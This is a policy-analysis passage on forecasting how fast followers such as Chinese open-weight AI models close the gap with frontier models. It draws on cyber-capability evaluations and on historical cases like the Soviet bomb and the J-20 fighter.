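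There are also arguments for letting AI spread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe and reject the view that export controls would concentrate power too much and that the United States should keep publishing the weights of its models. Supporters of this view believe wide access is safe because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Bostrom separately argues that openness makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits, which could be true even if attackers have the advantage.

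The two sides also disagree about how other governments would respond to a long lead. Anthropic expects it to deter aggression and make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage, so a two-year lead might provoke sabotage where a shorter one would not.

Gan's game gives some support to both views. A longer lead gives inspectors more time, which helps an agreement. But if the leader would also win a larger share of control in a race, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat. Raising the leader's share from 50% to 55% brings the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it is month 2.9. So whether a longer lead helps an agreement depends on how much it would increase the leader's share of control.

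A forecast can also turn out wrong because officials respond to it. Suppose that there is an 80% chance that the American lead will be under nine months in 2028 without new restrictions, and a 40% chance with them. A forecast of 80% would be much too high if officials read it, were alarmed and imposed the restrictions, while a forecast of 40% would be much too low if they read it and did nothing.

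A forecaster can allow for this if she knows how officials will react. Suppose she publishes a probability f of a short lead, and the chance that officials impose restrictions is also f. The true chance of a short lead is then 0.8 − 0.4f, which equals f at about 57%, so that is the only forecast that remains correct after officials have read it. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.16 she could expect if officials ignored her. Their reaction therefore makes the lead harder to forecast even if she understands it perfectly. In practice she would have to guess how strongly they would react and how well the restrictions would work.

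Forecasts can also help make themselves true. If American officials believe China will race whatever the United States does, they have less reason to offer a pause, and China then has more reason to race. Neither government would learn whether the original forecast was right.

### What strategy games can add

Strategy games let researchers watch people make these choices. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop AI and deal with their rivals. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races were often destabilising. International agreements appeared repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was often crucial, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

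This fits the argument that agreements are possible but fragile. However, the players risk nothing by choosing recklessly, and the designers decide in advance what AI can do and how quickly it improves. The facilitators' observations are also not a controlled comparison of short and long leads.

Such a comparison would need many more games. If players reached a lasting agreement in 30% of games with a short lead and 50% of games with a long one, researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they would learn only how players behave under one set of rules, and real governments might respond differently.

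## How well can outsiders forecast catching up?

Outsiders can forecast fairly well what followers will be able to do in a few months, because the leader can usually do it already. Their longer-range forecasts have been poor. Some forecasters overestimated by years how long rivals would take to catch up, and others expected rivals to catch up who never did. The best-known cases don't show that forecasts were worse where capabilities spread faster, but they are too few to settle the question.

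### Today's frontier as a forecast

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time between a frontier developer first reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. Toner argues that the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling after the first developer gets there, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever would have to control more and more people and ever smaller computers. She would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

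UK AISI's tests show how quickly costs can fall. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on cyber tasks that it and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 per task.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives forecasters early warning. If open-weight models are six months behind, today's best closed model shows roughly what anyone will be able to download in six months, and forecasters don't need to know which company will build it.

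Today's frontier models show what followers will be able to do only as far ahead as the lag. When open models were 14 months behind, a forecaster could predict their abilities a year ahead by looking at models that already existed. With a lag of six months, she also has to predict how far the frontier will move in the next six months. Suppose she expects Epoch AI's index to rise by 8 points a year, as it once did, and it rises by 15. Her forecast for followers a year from now will be 3.5 points too low even if she gets the lag right. Faster diffusion therefore makes followers' abilities a year ahead harder to forecast, although it may make their distance from the leader easier to forecast.

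Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders. It describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The publication says that similarly capable models have now arrived, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. By that account, the buffer lasted about four months. Defenders had less time than that to find flaws, because users also needed time to install the fixes.

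### Models that outsiders can't test

Open weights make followers unusually easy to observe. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it on a task its developer never considered, and the developer can't change or withdraw that copy. Epoch AI, for instance, tested models on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture and found that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones.

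Leaders have become harder to observe. Most people could not test Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that American companies may become wary of showing their most capable models because the government might restrict them. Followers also hold models back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to work on its safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well be keeping very good models private.

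Delays between finishing a model and releasing it can distort the measured lag. Suppose an American developer finishes each model three months before releasing it, while a Chinese developer waits one month. If the Chinese developer's public releases trail by six months, its finished models trail by eight, because the American developer waits two months longer to release.

If the American developer starts waiting five months instead of three, the public lag falls to four months while the real lag is still eight. An analyst with only public scores would report that China was catching up. The real lag might even be growing, since rivals can't train on a model's outputs before it is released.

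Comparisons that leave out the strongest models have a similar problem. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security compared two Chinese open-weight models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. Each test network had 14 flaws, so the difference was one flaw. The test also included no Anthropic models, so it can't show how far Chinese models are from the frontier.

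Government institutes can fill part of this gap. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it, and reported that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. Forecasters who used only public leaderboards would have missed that result. But they still depend on which models companies choose to share with the institutes, and when.

### Did an open-weight model match Mythos Preview on time?

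In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI later estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match the result between August and November. UK AISI had warned that its estimate might not apply to Mythos Preview, so this tests a simple extrapolation rather than the institute's own forecast.

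Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished the attack in July, slightly before this period began. It succeeded in one of ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it shortly before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones was more surprising than it would seem from UK AISI's shortest lag, which came from small, separate tasks. On this network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had only got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A forecaster who relied on that result would have expected a match in November, about four months later than Kimi K3 achieved it.

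However, one success in ten attempts is a low standard. A model with a 3% chance of finishing on each attempt has a 26% chance of finishing at least once in ten. Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The two most reliable American models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts, so Kimi K3 had probably not matched them, even though it finished once. The forecast needed to define "match", because whether it was early or too optimistic depends on the definition.

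GLM-5.3 came closer on another of Mythos Preview's abilities, building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Since GLM-5.3 came out in August, a forecast of a four-month lag would have been almost exactly right for this task.

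Outsiders can hardly expect to predict jumps in capability that the developer doesn't foresee. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements in post-training. It writes in *GLM-5.3*, its published description of the model, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

A model that matched Mythos Preview still trailed the leader, because American models had also improved. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate from Epoch AI. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment,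 although the scenarios were not identical.

UK AISI built its newest simulated network, Zero Energy, with more realistic protections and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one will break into Zero Energy between January and April 2027.

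UK AISI would have to test the open model under the same conditions to settle that forecast fairly. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. If the institute fixes the mistake before it tests an open model, a failure by that model won't be evidence that the lag has grown.

### Forecasts about nuclear weapons

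The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American forecasts of that date had varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, told the Secretary of War that a country with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years.

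Official intelligence forecasts also put the first Soviet atomic bomb too late. In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. The historian Donald Steury examines the failure in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

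One reason for the error is that American officials paid close attention to uranium, which they thought the Soviet Union lacked. They knew much less about what its spies had taken. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Forecasters of Chinese AI can make a similar mistake if they count chips but ignore copying.

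Forecasters later made the opposite error and overestimated how many countries would get the bomb. On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy said that unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China had joined the four by 1970, and Israel probably had too. India tested a device in 1974, which made seven at most by 1975, and there are nine today.

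Kennedy's statement was a conditional warning, so it isn't fair to score it as a plain prediction. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s partly because of fears like his. But other forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons without attaching a condition. Moeed Yusuf reviewed decades of forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that the weapons spread more slowly than most experts had expected. Many countries could have built a bomb but decided not to.

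That reason may not carry over well to AI. Building nuclear weapons is expensive and risks sanctions or attack, but downloading a good model carries very little risk, so far fewer governments are likely to refuse to do it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is closer for armed forces, which may have a capable model for years before they decide to rely on it in war.

American forecasts of the Chinese bomb were better. In December 1960, US intelligence judged that China would most probably test a bomb in 1963, though perhaps a year earlier or later. China tested one in October 1964. Analysts did worse in an estimate made only seven weeks before the test. They thought China would not be ready until after the end of the year because it lacked plutonium, but the Chinese bomb used enriched uranium.

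### Forecasts about stealth aircraft

The technology for stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, did not spread quickly, even with money and espionage. Many analysts had expected global trade and cyber espionage to let China copy advanced weapons at low cost. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli tested this in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) by comparing China's J-20 fighter with the American F-22. They conclude that China had still not matched the F-22, despite access to much foreign technology.

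Gilli and Gilli contrast this with the years before the First World War, when Germany quickly built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. They argue that weapons have since become so complex that a country can no longer copy them just by obtaining the plans. It also needs engineers and manufacturers with long experience making the parts work together, and it can't get that experience by spying.

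But an official forecast erred in the other direction. In July 2009 Robert Gates, the US Secretary of Defense, said China was projected to have no fighters of the F-22's generation by 2020. The J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. So China got a stealth fighter sooner than Gates expected, but took longer to match the F-22 than people who thought copying was easy had expected. As with Kimi K3, whether the follower was early depends on what counts as catching up.

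Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to building the next AI model than to using an existing one, because downloading an open-weight model, unlike stealing aircraft plans, provides the finished capability.

### Forecasts of China's lag in AI

In April 2024, Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said Chinese AI might be two years behind the American leaders. In May, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. These were estimates of the lag at the time, but someone who believed them would not have expected a Chinese model to match GPT-4, released in March 2023, before March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 had matched it by May 2024, after about 14 months.

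DeepSeek-R1 surprised many people in January 2025. It scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, according to State of AI. DeepSeek said training had cost just $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. The fall is a poor measure of how wrong investors had been about China's lag, because they may have changed their minds mainly about how many chips AI developers would need.

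The surprise led many commentators to conclude, wrongly, that China had caught up. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours estimated that China's best models were about six and a half months behind. In June 2025, two experts urged the United States to prepare for the possibility of losing the competition, according to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025). That advice can be sensible even if a loss is unlikely, so no one can tell from later events whether the experts were right.

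Extrapolating benchmark scores would have misled forecasters even more. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that the US lead on a test of general knowledge and language understanding fell from 17.5% at the end of 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. If that trend had continued for another year, China would have been about 17 points ahead by the end of 2025. The scores had converged because the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

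David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, estimated in 2025 that the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead" in models, and Fox Business quotes him as saying that the US lead in chips was longer. Epoch's estimate of 3.5 months for open models up to that October fits his range, but its average of about seven months for Chinese models since 2023 is above it. Sacks gave six to nine months on another occasion, which fits most measurements from 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that China was "nanoseconds behind", but he also wanted permission to sell more chips there.

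The intelligence warning of June 2026 is harder to score. The Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years. Axios reports that China and Japan had approached the frontier faster than the agencies expected, but it doesn't say when the agencies had expected this, so readers can't calculate the size of the error from its report. There is also no agreed test of whether a model could cripple a government.

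Some of the evidence for that alarm exaggerated how far rivals had come. Axios noted that Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5, but CAISI's wider tests put it about six months behind. Japan's Fugu Ultra reached its scores by switching between models that other companies had made publicly available, so it was not an independent rival and would lose much of its ability if those companies cut off access. But the agencies were right that the ability to build attacks would spread in months, as GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at this within about two months of the warning.

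*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, forecast the lag well. It described a leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026 and put China's share of the world's AI computing at about 12%. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months in spring 2026 and six months that summer, and Epoch estimated China's share of computing at about 10%. The scenario's more dramatic events, including the theft of a leading model in 2027, come later, so this success is weak evidence that they will happen.

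Expert panels have forecast frontier capabilities more often than how far followers lag behind. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss on an event judged unlikely doesn't show that a panel is badly calibrated, but a panel that underestimates the frontier will also underestimate what followers can do, even if it predicts the lag accurately.

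### Were the errors larger where diffusion was faster?

Dividing the expected wait by the actual wait makes these forecasts easier to compare. A ratio above 1 means the follower caught up sooner than forecasters expected.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, counted from the first American test (Hillenkoetter, 1948) | 8 years | about 4 years | about 2 |
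| Chinese stealth fighter, counted from when the F-22 entered service (Gates, 2009) | over 14 years | about 12 years | over 1.2 |
| Chinese match for GPT-4 (Tsai and Schmidt, 2024) | 24 to 36 months | about 14 months | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| China's lag in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | 6 months | 6 to 8 months | 0.75 to 1 |

The errors were smaller in months where diffusion was faster. The Soviet forecast was wrong by almost four years, and the 2024 estimates were wrong by 10 to 22 months. This is partly automatic, because a forecast that something will happen within two years can't be four years too late. Proportionally, the errors about the Soviet bomb and GPT-4 were similar. Kennedy's warning had the largest proportional error, since it implied 11 to 16 new nuclear powers by 1975 and there were at most three. Nuclear weapons spread the most slowly of these technologies.

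These cases therefore don't support the claim that faster diffusion makes catching up harder to forecast, but they are too weak to count against it. They involve different events and periods, and people remember most of them because someone's forecast was badly wrong.

Forecasters can seem far less accurate than they are because people remember misses more often than successes. For example, if 20 of 100 forecasts miss, and historians remember nine in ten of the misses but only one in ten of the successes, they will remember 18 misses and 8 successes. They will then conclude that forecasters are wrong about 69% of the time, instead of 20%. The 1960 estimate of China's bomb is the kind of success they would probably forget.

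Selection also affects which way the errors seem to go. A rival that catches up earlier than forecast shocks people and gets attention, but a late arrival is easy to overlook because nothing happens on the forecast date. A collection of famous misses will therefore tend to make rivals look faster than forecasters expect, even if early and late arrivals are equally common.

### A study that would answer the question

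A good historical study would choose its archives before looking at how the forecasts turned out. Researchers might collect every dated forecast of a rival's progress from declassified US intelligence estimates on nuclear weapons, missiles and aircraft. They would record what the forecaster predicted, how far ahead and with what probability. Someone who had not seen the forecasts would then decide when each rival had caught up.

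The researchers would have to include forecasts about rivals that never caught up. Leaving them out would make diffusion look faster than it was and hide mistakes like the one in Kennedy's warning. The researchers would also need to report errors in months and as ratios, and to compare forecasts made equally far ahead.

If errors follow a bell curve and are typically one and a half times as large where diffusion is fast, about 50 independent forecasts where it is fast and 50 where it is slow would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But 50 analysts' forecasts of the same Soviet test would count as little more than one case, because the analysts would all be surprised together.

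Researchers could start collecting forecasts for AI now. Each time a leading model reached a new level on a private test, a panel would give probabilities for the month in which an open-weight model would first match it. An institute such as UK AISI would define a match in advance, for example as six successes in ten attempts rather than a single success, and test each new open model under the same conditions.

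Some of these tests would involve abilities that rivals could copy from a public model, and others would involve abilities the leader had kept private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Researchers could then compare the panel's errors for the two groups. But developers hold back their most dangerous models, which may be harder to match for reasons other than secrecy. The panel would therefore also need to forecast how fast the frontier would move, so that researchers could separate errors about diffusion from errors about progress.
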